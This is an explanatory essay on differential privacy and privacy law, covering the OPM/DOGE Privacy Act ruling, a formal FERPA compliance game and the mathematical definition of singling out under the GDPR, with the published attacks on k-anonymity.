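In early 2025 the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on tens of millions of past, current and aspiring federal workers, gave members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, access to its systems. Unions and federal workers sued. *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that on October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote found that OPM had violated the Privacy Act of 1974's limits on disclosure and its requirement for security safeguards. The government had argued that the recipients were OPM employees and that OPM had found no evidence that anyone extracted or improperly shared the data. Cote has not yet decided on a remedy, and the government won on a separate claim that DOGE had exceeded its legal powers.

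The ruling depended on whether the access was needed and whether OPM granted it with care. According to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026), OPM gave administrative-level permissions to 20 people who had not completed the required privacy training. The government said these people were modernising the agency. Judge Cote found no explanation of why this work required personal information when earlier modernisation had not, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026).

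Differential privacy would not have prevented any of this. Its standard version assumes that a trustworthy organisation holds the exact data and adds noise to what it releases. Even if OPM had published every statistic with ε = 0.1, the 20 people could still have opened the original files. Dwork states that differential privacy deals with the risk that remains after an organisation has solved the problems of who gets access, where the data go and what people use them for.

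Pan-privacy, a stronger version of differential privacy, protects against some intrusions. Dwork describes a program that estimates how many different internet addresses visit a site. For each possible address, it stores one random bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When an address appears, the program redraws its bit with a slight bias towards 1 and discards the address. Anyone who seizes the table of bits sees only random values, but the share of ones still shows roughly how many addresses appeared. The method works only for organisations that can do without exact records, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) needs them to administer employment and pensions.

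### Concrete harm and tiny shifts

The OPM case also raised the question of what counts as an injury. To sue in a federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete harm. Under *TransUnion*, that harm must bear a close relationship to one that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as disclosure of private information or intrusion upon seclusion. The government argued that access alone was not enough and that the workers had to show somebody had looked at or used their records.

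Cote rejected this argument in an earlier decision in the case, the *Opinion and Order* (2025) of April 3. She found that the workers had alleged actual use, but that the law did not require it because an intrusion is complete when it happens. In a precedent she cited, setting up a recorder and pressing the button was enough, even if nobody ever listened. At that stage she was testing only the workers' allegations, not the evidence. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026) reports that another federal judge, Christopher Cooper, also found that workers had adequately alleged a concrete injury.

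One of the harms in the April decision is close to what differential privacy prevents. For some workers, simply appearing in OPM's records could compromise a sensitive government role. If neighbouring datasets differ by the presence of one person, the guarantee limits how well readers of published statistics can infer whether someone is in the records. It does not limit what people with a login can learn.

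The definition also counts changes that probably no court would treat as an injury, such as a rise in suspicion from 1% to 1.1%. An exact count of a country's population violates this form of differential privacy for every ε, just as the exact total for the register of addiction patients does. But no attacker has counted everyone in the country except Alice, and she would struggle to show a concrete harm.

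Under *TransUnion*, a risk of future harm can support a court order to stop a practice if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", but the risk alone may not support damages. A proof with a small ε would probably help an agency most against a request for such an order, since the agency could argue that its next table adds too little risk. But the concrete-harm rule determines only who may sue in federal court, so a census employee who unlawfully discloses answers commits a crime whether or not a respondent could sue.

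### Purpose, consent and context

The Privacy Act grew out of the Fair Information Practice Principles, which a U.S. government report set out in 1973. *Differential Privacy*, by Myers and Nelson, lists eight of them in a modern form, including consent to collection, a stated purpose, use only for that purpose, accurate data, security and accountability. Myers and Nelson regard differential privacy as a technology that builds such principles into a system because its developers take them into account. Whether it does so depends on the developers, because the formal guarantee also holds for data that a company collected by deception and analysed for a purpose it never mentioned.

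The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a more general account of what is missing. It judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting the information comes from. It considers whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects a family doctor to send test results to a specialist in confidence, but the doctor would violate those norms by sending them to the patient's employer.

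A disclosure can satisfy either differential privacy or this theory while failing the other. The letter to the specialist is proper, but it has no finite ε because it contains the patient's exact results. If the doctor sold noisy statistics about all patients to an advertiser, the sale could have a very small ε and still violate the patients' expectations. The two approaches are historically connected, since Dwork and Naor credit conversations with Nissenbaum for their interest in privacy.

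This limits what a proof can settle in court. The proof can show that a table reveals little about Alice, which is most of what section 9 requires of a publication. When a law also requires consent or a proper purpose, the organisation has to prove those separately.

### The "Fool's Gold" critique

Bambauer, Muralidhar and Sarathy's *Fool's Gold*, the best-known legal critique of differential privacy, warns policymakers that adopting it as the gold standard would be a "disastrous mistake". The paper argues that differential privacy suits only a narrow set of research uses and that most analyses using it would produce absurd results, such as an average income in the negative millions or a correlation well above 1.

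The argument against differential privacy is strongest as a dilemma, in which a small ε adds enough noise to ruin most of the statistics researchers want, while a large ε preserves the statistics but guarantees almost no privacy. On this view, society loses accurate statistics to protect against an attacker who already knows nearly everything. One reader who joined the debate online, and who described doing medical research, gave the example of a dataset of 100 million hospital visits, where an attacker who already has 99,999,999 of them hardly needs the last one.

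The absurd incomes are easy to reproduce. Suppose a town of 1,000 people publishes its average income with ε = 1 and allows for incomes of up to $1 billion. One resident can change the total by up to $1 billion, so the published figure will be off by an average of about $1 million and will often be negative.

*An exercise in careful misreading* (2014), a reply from a researcher in the field, argues that this kind of example applies to one way of adding noise, not to the definition. The town can cap incomes at $200,000, which cuts the average error from noise to $200. The result will be too low if many residents earn more, but the town can disclose both sources of error. It can also replace a correlation above 1 with 1, just as an agency can replace a negative count with zero. According to the reply, researchers who know how the noise was generated can calculate how far a figure is likely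 to be from the truth.

Mathematical results also count against the charge that the attacker is a fantasy. Dwork describes a theorem about a database with one sensitive yes-or-no fact per person. If an attacker can ask how many people in each possible group have a "yes", and no answer is off by more than E, the attacker can reconstruct the field for all but at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and errors of at most 20, at most 80 of the reconstructed values are wrong. The attacker does not need to know anyone's data beforehand. Asking about every group is impossible in practice, but a later part of the same result shows that about n(log n)² random questions are enough for n people, provided that the noise is well below the square root of n. Many accurate statistics can therefore expose individuals even when each one looks harmless.

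The reply concedes that differential privacy, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, is probably a poor choice where a legal standard is stricter than that. It also concedes that differential privacy is not the best solution for every kind of data sharing, partly because some laws require the release of individual records.

Later practice has not fully vindicated either side. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) calls differential privacy the gold standard in privacy-preserving machine learning, while *The Limits of Differential Privacy* warns that it is "not a silver bullet" and contrasts it with the approach of statistical offices, which traditionally start with useful data and then look for suitable protection. Myers and Nelson cite the company Snips, which reported that a model trained on 1,000 observations with Laplace noise was as accurate as one trained on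 a million with Google's method. Both methods protect privacy, so the comparison does not show how much that protection reduces accuracy.

Small groups do face a dilemma between accuracy and privacy. In the town of 1,000, an average error of $200 is tolerable. With the same cap and ε, the average error for a street of ten people would be $20,000. Reducing it to $200 would require raising ε to 100, and a judge would then have no reason to give the proof any weight.

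## Turning the student records law into a mathematical test

To prove that a program complies with a statute, someone must first express the statute's requirement mathematically. In 2018, Nissim and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, did this for FERPA, the American student records law. They described a game in which an attacker tries to learn something private about a student from a school's published statistics. They then proved that the output of a differentially private program barely improves any attacker's chances, and concluded that such programs meet FERPA's privacy requirements.

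### What the regulations ask of a school

A school generally needs written consent before disclosing personally identifiable information from a student's records. One exception covers directory information, which the eCFR defines as information that "would not generally be considered harmful or an invasion of privacy if disclosed". Examples include names, addresses, dates of birth, and the height and weight of athletes. Each school draws up its own list of directory information and may publish it after giving families notice and a chance to opt out.

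Another exception lets a school release de-identified information without consent after making a "reasonable determination" that nobody can identify a student from it. The school has to consider its other releases and any other reasonably available information.

Nissim and colleagues assume that FERPA applies to a table of exam results, although some lawyers might argue that it doesn't because the table contains no names. They assume this partly because the Department of Education discussed tables when it revised the definition of identifiable information in the Federal Register (2008). According to the Department, learning that one of 100 Hispanic girls failed to graduate does not identify her. But if other tables show that she was in special education, and that only one Hispanic girl in twelfth grade was, many people at the school would know who she is.

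The Department also explained that the "reasonable person in the school community" is a hypothetical average individual who knows at least what people at the school generally know. If students and teachers know who brought a gun to class, the district is not allowed to report that it suspended a student for doing so, even if nobody else in town could name the student.

However, a school may ignore people with special knowledge. In another of the Department's examples, people at a school do not generally know that one student is HIV-positive. The school may reveal that it suspended its only HIV-positive student, although anyone who knows the diagnosis would learn of the suspension. Nissim and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because anyone who knows of the suspension could learn the diagnosis. They also point to guidance from one of the Department's contractors that excludes teachers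 and coaches from the test, but the Department's own gun example includes them.

### The game

The game turns these rules into a procedure with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses every student's directory information. For each student, the attacker also states how likely every combination of private facts is, such as a 10% chance that Samuel has both a learning disability and a recent suspension.
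2. The attacker picks one student as the target and one question about that student's private facts, such as whether Farid failed an exam.
3. The game draws each student's private facts at random according to the attacker's probabilities and runs the program on the resulting records. The program does not know the target or the question.
4. The attacker sees the output and answers the question. A correct answer wins.

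The baseline is the attacker's success rate in an ideal version of the game, where the attacker makes the same choices but never sees any output. If 80% of the students at a school have a learning disability, an attacker who guesses that a particular student has one will be right 80% of the time. A program that always prints zero would leave this success rate unchanged, so it protects privacy perfectly even though the attacker often wins.

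Let p be the attacker's best chance of winning without the output. A program passes the test if, for every attacker,

Pr[the attacker wins with the output] ≤ (1 + ε) × p

With ε = 0.1, an attacker's 60% chance of guessing correctly may rise to 66%. Nissim and colleagues also apply the limit to decreases. An attacker with a 99% chance of being right would have a 1% chance if they deliberately gave the less likely answer. That 1% could fall only to about 0.9%, so the 99% can rise only to about 99.1%.

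The limit is a multiple of the attacker's original chance because a fixed number of percentage points would be too loose for rare facts. If one student in 10,000 has a certain condition, a limit of one percentage point would let the attacker's chance rise from 0.01% to 1.01%, about a hundredfold.

The game draws the students' facts from the attacker's own probabilities, so the attacker's beliefs are always accurate. Otherwise, no useful statistic could pass, because correcting an attacker's false beliefs would count as a breach, as it did under Dalenius's test.

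### Choosing the strictest reading

Where FERPA's wording allows several readings, Nissim and colleagues generally choose the one that protects students most.

| Unclear point in FERPA | Choice in the game |
|---|---|
| Whether statistics can disclose information about a student | They can |
| Which facts are directory information | The attacker decides and sees all of them |
| What people in the school community know | The attacker may hold any accurate beliefs about each student |
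| How skilled or motivated the attacker is | Unlimited skill and any motive |
| What the attacker has to learn | The answer to any question about the student's private facts, such as whether the student failed, even without the exact score |
| How certain the attacker has to become | Any improvement beyond the set factor counts |

A proof against a highly skilled attacker also covers an average one, because the skilled attacker could use any method that the average one can. An attacker's knowledge is harder to account for because it also raises the baseline. An attacker who already knows Farid's result wins every time, so the output can't improve their chances. A proof that covered only well-informed attackers might therefore hold for a program that reveals a lot to people who know little. The game avoids this problem by requiring the limit to hold for whatever beliefs the attacker chooses,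 from near certainty to almost complete ignorance.

The game is meant to identify programs that comply with FERPA under every reasonable reading of the law. A school whose program passes doesn't need to settle whether teachers and coaches belong to the school community, because the game already allows for an attacker who knows everything they know.

### Why differentially private programs pass

The proof starts with the ideal version of the game, in which the attacker sees nothing. It then changes that version step by step into the real one, checking how much the attacker can gain from each change.

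The game first copies all the school's records except Farid's, then runs the program on this copy but keeps the output secret. Neither change helps the attacker, who still sees nothing.

The attacker then sees the output from the copy. This doesn't help either, because the output contains no information about Farid's facts, which were drawn independently of everyone else's. The attacker could have produced an equally useful output alone by inventing records for the other students from the same probabilities and running the program on them.

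In the final step, the program runs on the full records, including Farid's, and the attacker can gain something for the first time. The two sets of records differ by one student, so differential privacy limits how much the probability of any set of outputs can change. One such set consists of the outputs that lead the attacker to the correct answer. It follows that

Pr[the attacker wins with the output] ≤ e^ε × p

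For small ε, e^ε is almost the same as 1 + ε. They are 1.105 and 1.1 at ε = 0.1, but 2.7 and 2 at ε = 1, so a program's ε can't be used directly as the legal test's ε when the program's ε is large. Approximate differential privacy also adds δ to the right-hand side, which could matter if p is tiny.

### A count of failing students

Nissim and colleagues adapt an example from federal guidance in which ten English learners take a test and only one, Monifa, reaches the "proficient" level. If the school publishes the exact results, Monifa can tell that she is the one proficient student and conclude that the other nine, including her friend Farid, did not reach that level.

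In the game, an exact count of failing students can reveal one student's result. Suppose the attacker knows every result except Farid's and thinks Farid is equally likely to have passed or failed. If the school publishes the exact number of failures, the attacker can subtract the known failures and work out whether Farid failed. This raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, far above the 55% limit for ε = 0.1.

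If the school adds Laplace noise with ε = 0.1, the attacker's best strategy is to guess whichever of the two possible totals is closer to the published figure. This guess is right about 52.4% of the time, so this attacker stays within the limit. But the noise has an average size of 10, so the count would be useless for a group as small as Monifa's.

The result also depends heavily on ε. With ε = 1, the test would let the attacker's chance double from 50% to 100%, so even releasing the exact count would stay within the limit for this attacker. For yes-or-no questions, the test rules out little unless ε is well below 1.

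### Is the game strict enough?

The legal conclusion requires that FERPA set a minimum level of protection, that the game be at least as strict as that minimum, and that the theorem hold for the game. If all three are true, a school that publishes statistics with a suitable program meets FERPA's requirements for de-identified data. The theorem is sound within its assumptions, but there are several reasons to doubt that the game is strict enough, most of which Nissim and colleagues raise themselves.

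The most serious problem is that the game treats students' private facts as independent. Suppose everyone at a school knows that the principal suspended either all 20 members of a team after a party or none of them, and considers the two equally likely. The school publishes the number of suspended team members with ε = 0.1 for each student. A reader can then guess any player's outcome with about 82% accuracy, although the limit in the game would be 55%. The theorem doesn't apply because the players' records are linked, like those of the six relatives in the hereditary disease example. An average member of the school community could easily know about such a link, so the game may be weaker than FERPA here. Nissim and colleagues suggest allowing limited links between students in a future version, but accept that no useful guarantee is possible for arbitrary links.

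The game also requires the attacker to choose a target in advance, whereas a data broker would be happy to learn about any student. Kasiviswanathan and Smith's program publishes one random person's full record. With 10,000 students, an attacker with a 50% chance of correctly answering a question about a chosen student would improve only to 50.005%, but the broker would learn everything in some student's record. Nissim and colleagues sketch two more games, one in which the attacker picks the student after seeing the output and one in which the attacker sees several releases. They report that differentially private programs pass both, but leave out the full proofs.

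FERPA's clause about requesters who already know which student a record concerns fits the game poorly. In the Federal Register, the Department explained that redacting records for such requesters would be a "useless formality". Nissim and colleagues respond that a program that passes their test barely improves anyone's guesses, whatever they already know. This addresses the clause's purpose but perhaps not its wording, which includes no requirement that the requester learn anything new.

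FERPA does not specify a value for ε. Nissim and colleagues leave the choice to future work and suggest starting with a value that reflects the intent behind current best practices. Until someone justifies a value, the claim that differential privacy satisfies FERPA is incomplete, because the theorem also holds for values of ε too large to protect anyone.

### Open standards and changing readings

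A lawyer might object that FERPA is vague on purpose. The Department declined to list every indirect identifier because it wanted to give schools "maximum flexibility." It also does not approve particular methods in advance, as Nissim and Wood noted.

Nissim and colleagues' proposed test keeps this flexibility, because schools could still justify other methods case by case. Differential privacy also has less need for a separate judgment about each dataset than older techniques do, since its guarantee holds for every dataset, whatever else the attacker knows. A school would still have to make its own "reasonable determination", but it could rely on the proof for much of it.

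Courts and agencies can also change how they read the rules. The 2008 revision replaced an older test, based on whether information made a student's identity "easily traceable", because the Department feared that this wording suggested a low standard. When the 2018 article appeared, courts usually deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court limited this deference to regulations that remain genuinely ambiguous after a court has tried to interpret them. A court may therefore reject guidance that a school has relied on.

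In a preprint of the article, Nissim and colleagues say that their argument also covers reasonable interpretations "that may be adopted in the future". The claim is persuasive if a new reading changes only how much the reasonable person knows or how certain that person must be, since the game already makes strict assumptions about both. It is less persuasive if the new reading creates a different kind of duty. Cole and Donley (2026) report in *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* that the Department issued guidance in March 2025 that schools violate FERPA if their policies prohibit telling parents about a student's gender identity. A theorem about published statistics does not address a duty to give parents information.

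The regulations may also change. According to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026), the Department planned to propose revisions in September 2026, including to the definition of education records and the rules on disclosures to outside vendors. A new definition could change which data FERPA covers without affecting the proof for data it still covers.

### The cost of a strict test

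The strict assumptions that make the proof convincing also rule out releases that FERPA probably allows. For example, the Department does not regard an exact count of one non-graduate among 100 Hispanic girls as identifying on its own. In the game, however, an attacker may know the results of the other 99 girls and can then work out the last one. The Department might well say that the school may ignore such an attacker because they have personal knowledge of the circumstances.

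Common reporting practice could fail the test for the same reason. Nissim and colleagues cite a 2010 federal survey in which 39 states set the minimum group size for reporting results at ten students. An exact result for a group of ten fails the game when ε is small. The Department does not accept a minimum group size as sufficient in every case, but it doesn't prohibit the practice.

Nissim and colleagues reply that they claim only that differential privacy is enough to satisfy FERPA, not that FERPA requires it. Anyone who prefers another method could build a weaker model of FERPA and defend its assumptions. This is a good answer as long as nobody treats the strict test as compulsory. If a regulator did, schools could be unable to publish accurate figures for small groups, even where the law allows it.

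### Who would have to accept the proof

No court or regulator has to accept the argument. Nissim and colleagues say that schools using differentially private programs can be highly confident that an official is very unlikely to find a violation. Parents and students cannot sue to enforce FERPA, so the Department would usually be the first authority to judge such a proof. It seeks voluntary compliance before taking enforcement action, which further reduces the risk for a school that can document its reasoning.

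Nissim and colleagues cite no court or regulator that had accepted such a proof, and they describe official approval as something agencies could offer in future. The course slides *Privacy Law & DP* (Honaker, Nanayakkara and Vadhan, 2025) also present the FERPA argument without citing any official adoption. Neither work surveys legal practice, but a school that wants to rely on the proof should not assume that a precedent exists.

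### Applying the method to other laws

Honaker and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2018 article, teach the method as a general procedure. A researcher picks a legal concept, analyses what the law says about it and builds a mathematical model. The researcher then checks the model against the legal analysis and compares the model with differential privacy. The FERPA game gives a sufficient condition for compliance, whereas later work on singling out in European law was meant to give a necessary one, so that failing the test would indicate a breach.

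Earlier researchers had translated parts of HIPAA and an American financial privacy law into formal logic. According to Nissim and colleagues, this works for rules about who may send what to whom, such as whether a doctor may share a patient's file with that patient. But each statement in such a system is either true or false, and the systems often rely on someone else to define key terms such as "non-public information". The game can also handle partial leaks, which matter when an organisation publishes an average or a count.

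Other privacy laws may be harder to model as games. HIPAA's expert route describes the attacker in less detail than FERPA does and leaves the expert to decide how to show that a risk is "very small". Title 13's confidentiality rule is so brief that a model would have to rely heavily on the Census Bureau's policies and past decisions. *Bridging Privacy Definitions*, by Privacy Tools for Sharing Research Data, the research group behind the article, promotes the method as a way to show that a technology satisfies "any given legal standard". The article supports a more modest claim, since it says the argument will likely need changes for both HIPAA and Title 13.

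Researchers have taken a similar approach to deletion rights and copyright. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, compare a company that has deleted someone's data on request with one that never received the data. The first company complies if what it still holds, together with what everyone else has seen, is almost the same in both cases. For copyright, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose near access-freeness, which limits how much a generative model's outputs can differ from those of a model trained without access to the protected work. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, object that copyright law allows people to reuse ideas and, under fair use, some protected expression, so tests modelled on privacy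 can prohibit lawful outputs. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, shows that near access-freeness can also be too weak, because a model that satisfies it may still enable users to copy protected works word for word.

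## Singling out under European data protection law

The GDPR uses the words "singling out" only once, in Recital 26, as an example of how someone might identify a person, and doesn't define them. A very similar recital in the EU's older Data Protection Directive didn't include the words. Anyone testing an anonymisation method against Recital 26 therefore needs a definition from elsewhere. The usual source is the Article 29 Working Party, the EU advisory body that the EDPB replaced in May 2018.

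### Three criteria and a table of verdicts

Under the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), an effective anonymisation method should prevent singling out, linkability and inference. Singling out is the ability to "isolate" records in the dataset that identify a person. Linkability is the ability to connect two records about the same person or group, whether in one database or two. Inference is deducing, with significant probability, the value of one attribute from the values of others, as a reader could do for the hypertension patients in Sweeney's k-anonymous table.

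The opinion cites a study of the movements of 1.5 million people over 15 months as an example of singling out without names. Codes had replaced the names in the data, but four location points were enough to single out 95% of the people.

The Working Party then assessed whether each risk remains under the common methods. The table shows five of its verdicts. One method, l-diversity, refines k-anonymity by requiring every group of matching records to contain several different values of a sensitive field, which would rule out Sweeney's hypertension group.

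| Method | Singling out a risk? | Linkability a risk? | Inference a risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation (codes in place of names) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise addition | Yes | May not be | May not be |
| k-anonymity | No | Yes | Yes |
| l-diversity | No | Yes | May not be |
| Differential privacy | May not be | May not be | May not be |

The Working Party answered "No" for k-anonymity because a reader should not be able to pick out one person if k people share the same values. It was more cautious about differential privacy, and thought singling out should be impossible if the program releases only statistics and follows well-chosen rules. It also treated differentially private results as personal data while the data controller keeps the original records. That objection concerns what the controller can do with its own files, so it would apply to almost any method.

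k-anonymity therefore got the better verdict on the only criterion that the GDPR names. Cohen and Nissim (2020), in *Towards formalizing the GDPR's notion of singling out*, reached the opposite conclusion by giving the term a mathematical definition.

### Isolation and chance

Cohen and Nissim begin by defining "isolate". They imagine a dataset of n records, one per person, each drawn independently from the same probability distribution. A program turns the dataset into a release. An attacker sees only the release and produces a predicate, a rule that is either true or false of any record, such as "born on 15 March". The predicate isolates a record if it is true of exactly one of the n records.

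The test uses the original records because some releases, such as a table of averages, have no rows to isolate. The predicate may depend only on what a record contains, so "the seventh row" is not a valid predicate.

The simplest definition would require that no attacker can isolate anyone, but no program can meet it. Suppose the dataset covers 365 random people and birthdays are spread evenly over the year. An attacker who has seen no release at all says "born on 15 March". The chance that a particular person was born on that day and the other 364 were not is 1/365 × (364/365)^364. Any of the 365 people could be the one, so the chance of isolating somebody is

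365 × 1/365 × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%

The attacker has learned nothing about anyone, so a sensible definition has to discount success by chance. But allowing a flat 37% success rate would be too generous, because a program that published somebody's complete record one time in three would pass.

Cohen and Nissim solve this by making the allowance depend on how specific the predicate is. The weight of a predicate, w, is the probability that it is true of one random draw from the distribution. A predicate chosen without seeing the release isolates a record with probability

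n × w × (1 − w)^(n − 1)

This probability peaks at about 37% when w is 1/n, as in the birthday case, and falls towards zero as the predicate becomes more specific. In their example, the attacker describes a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March. If that fits one person in ten million, the chance of isolating one of the 365 people by luck is about 1 in 27,000. An attacker who succeeds 10% of the time with descriptions like this succeeds less often than the birthday guesser but about 2,700 times more often than luck alone would allow, so the release must have helped.

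Earlier guidance supports this approach. In a 2007 opinion, the Working Party observed that a very common surname won't single someone out from a whole country but probably will in a classroom. The formula includes both the rarity of the name and the size of the group.

### The formal definition

The baseline, base(n, w), is the best chance that an attacker has of isolating a record without the release, using a predicate of weight at most w. A program is secure against predicate singling out, with parameters ε, δ and a maximum weight no greater than 1/n, if for every attacker, every distribution and every w up to that maximum,

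Pr[the attacker isolates a record with a predicate of weight at most w] ≤ e^ε × base(n, w) + δ

The ε and δ here resemble those of differential privacy, but they limit how far an attacker can beat the baseline.

Cohen and Nissim concentrate on predicates whose weight is negligible, which in cryptography means that the weight shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the dataset size n grows. Such a predicate probably fits only one person in the population. The baseline is then negligible too, so the requirement is that an attacker's chance of isolating anyone with such a predicate must also be negligible.

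### Why differential privacy passes

Cohen and Nissim prove that a differentially private program prevents predicate singling out if its ε stays below some fixed number as the dataset grows and its δ is negligible.

The proof treats singling out as a kind of overfitting, in which a rule fits the data much better than it fits the population behind them. Suppose the program runs on a dataset in which a random stranger's record has replaced Alice's. The release then has nothing to do with Alice, so a predicate of weight w that the attacker builds from it is true of her with probability w. Differential privacy limits how much this probability can change when the program uses her real record. It can rise to at most e^ε × w + δ. The same limit applies to each of the n people, so the chance that the predicate is true of anybody in the data is at most

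n × (e^ε × w + δ)

In a dataset of 10,000 people, an attacker using a description that fits one person in a billion would isolate somebody by chance about once in 100,000 attempts. Differential privacy with ε = 1 and a tiny δ limits the attacker's success rate to about one in 37,000. With ε = 10, the limit is 22%.

The theorem covers both programs because 10 and 1 are both fixed numbers. It describes what happens as datasets grow indefinitely, so a regulator with one dataset of 10,000 people would have to calculate the actual figure. The formula also shows why δ must be far smaller than 1/n. The program that publishes one random person's record has δ = 1/n, which brings the limit to 100% and makes it useless.

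### Exact counts, alone and together

A program can prevent predicate singling out without being differentially private, for example by publishing only a single exact count. A count of n people has only n + 1 possible values, so an attacker without the release could guess it at random with a 1 in n + 1 chance of being right. Seeing the count can therefore improve the attacker's chances by a factor of at most n + 1, and a negligible chance multiplied by n + 1 is still negligible. This result assumes that the attacker knows nothing else about the dataset. An exact count failed in the FERPA game, where the attacker could know every other student's result.

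Several exact counts together can still fail to prevent singling out. Suppose a website answers questions about the 365 people. An attacker asks how many were born on a particular date, trying different dates until the answer is 1. The attacker then asks how many people born on that date are women, and the answer, 1 or 0, shows whether that person is a woman. After 30 such questions about unrelated traits, each shared by half the population, the attacker has a description that would fit about one person in 390 billion. Cohen and Nissim show that, in general, the number of counts needs to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of n.

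Statistical offices often suppress small counts, but this does not stop the attack. The attacker can add a large group to every question, for example by asking how many people either live at an even house number or were born on 15 March. Subtracting the number who live at even house numbers recovers the small count, as long as the person born on 15 March does not live at an even number.

Cohen and Nissim also construct a more artificial pair of programs. One publishes a secret key derived from some of the records, and the other publishes another person's record encrypted with the same key. Either release is harmless alone, but together they reveal the record.

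They suspect that any reasonable definition of singling out would permit a single count and so have the same weakness. They therefore recommend using their definition to reject methods, not to approve them. Regulators have some reason to be careful about approvals. In *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation*, Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021) mention a commercial tool that the French regulator CNIL had certified as delivering "GDPR-level anonymity". Two of them had shown that the tool was vulnerable to reconstruction, in which an attacker combines many answers to recover the underlying data.

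### How the attack on k-anonymity works

The attack on k-anonymity uses the same birthday trick within a small group. Suppose a hospital publishes a table with k = 5, in which five patients share the description "woman, ZIP code starting 9101, born 1970–1974" and dozens of other fields about their treatment.

1. The attacker copies the group's description. It is true of the five patients and, because it has so many details, almost certainly of nobody else in the data.
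2. The attacker adds a rule that should fit about one in five of the people it describes, such as "born in 1972".
3. The longer description isolates a patient if exactly one of the five was born in 1972. If the birth years are independent and evenly spread, this happens with probability 5 × 1/5 × (4/5)⁴, or about 41%.

For larger groups, the success rate falls towards 37%. The baseline for such a detailed description is close to zero, so nearly all of the attacker's success comes from the table. The attacker needs no voter list or other outside source.

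In the general theorem, the success rate is about η × 37%, where η is the probability that the group's description has a low enough weight. Cohen and Nissim expect η to be high because k-anonymity software is designed to preserve as much detail as possible, but they do not measure it. For a table that gives only sex and decade of birth, η would be near zero and the attack would fail. The theorem also requires enough variation among the records for the added rule to split a group. Where the theorem applies, it also covers l-diversity and t-closeness, a further refinement that requires the sensitive values in each group to resemble those in the whole table.

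Some k-anonymous methods are much easier to attack. In the preprint of their paper, Cohen and Nissim describe one that sorts the records and publishes the lowest and highest values in each group. If the published range of salaries is €41,250 to €58,900, someone in the group earns exactly €41,250. When each record is a single long number, each end of the range is a complete record, so the attacker can isolate a person every time.

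### Stronger attacks and the student data

An attacker who tries the 2020 method on many groups will isolate somebody in roughly four out of ten of them, but cannot tell which attempts worked. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) presents attacks that let the attacker tell when they have succeeded.

Cohen's attacks exploit software that is minimal, meaning it hides no more than k-anonymity requires. For example, a table with k = 2 might record whether each person is old and whether they are rich. The software shows that two people are old but hides whether either is rich. If both had been rich, or neither, it could have shown that value without making their rows different. A reader can conclude that one is rich and the other is not, so "old and rich" describes exactly one of them. Cohen calls this downcoding because it reverses the step that made the values coarser.

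Cohen proves that for certain kinds of data, every minimal method that coarsens values along a fixed hierarchy, such as city, country and continent, is vulnerable. An attacker can produce a long list of highly specific descriptions and, with probability close to 1, every one isolates a different person. In one version, the list covers everyone in the dataset. The attacks work even if the data holder treats every field as a quasi-identifier, which removes the common defence that earlier failures of k-anonymity came from overlooking a field.

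These theorems are narrower than the 2020 result. They apply to two data distributions that Cohen chose for the purpose, one fairly natural and the other contrived, and the attacker may know the distribution. Cohen left tests on real software for later work and knew of no package that guarantees minimality.

Cohen attacked one real dataset. Harvard and MIT had collected data on 597,692 people who registered for 17 online courses on the EdX platform. To comply with FERPA, their research team, guided by the universities' lawyers, chose k-anonymity with k = 5 and published records on 476,532 students. Cohen looked for matching LinkedIn profiles for 135 of them and re-identified three, each of whom had failed to complete at least one course. He concludes that thousands more students may be vulnerable.

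Using only a public website, the attacker carried out a linkage attack like Sweeney's, so the result is not evidence that downcoding works in practice. The success rate, three out of 135, was also low. But the attack counters the argument that k-anonymity fails only when amateurs apply it, because specialists working under a privacy law produced this release.

### The "legal theorem"

Nissim (2021), in *Privacy*, presents the legal consequence as a "legal theorem": k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness fail to prevent singling out as the GDPR requires. A "legal corollary" adds that they do not meet the GDPR's standard for anonymisation. The argument has four premises:

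1. Personal data become anonymous only if nobody can identify the people in them by means reasonably likely to be used.
2. Singling out is one of those means, so a method that anonymises data must prevent it.
3. The mathematical definition asks no more than the GDPR does, so a method that permits predicate singling out also permits singling out in the legal sense.
4. Typical k-anonymity methods permit predicate singling out.

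Recital 26 supports the first two premises fairly directly, although a lawyer could reply that it requires people to consider singling out but doesn't prohibit every instance. The fourth premise combines a theorem with the expectation that η is high in practice.

The main dispute is likely to be over whether the mathematical definition is no stricter than the law. Nissim explains that he and his colleagues deliberately made it lenient. It considers only independent random records and attackers without outside information, although the legislators probably also had attacks like Sweeney's in mind. A method that is supposed to anonymise any data against any attacker should at least succeed in this easy case.

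The definition may, however, be stricter than the law in one respect, because it accepts any predicate, no matter how artificial. Suppose a company replaces each record with a code calculated from it by a public formula that nobody can reverse. An attacker can still isolate someone with the predicate "the person whose record produces the code 7F3A", without knowing who that is. The Working Party supports Cohen and Nissim on this point, since it found that hashing, a technique of this kind, leaves a risk of singling out because the code is unique to one person.

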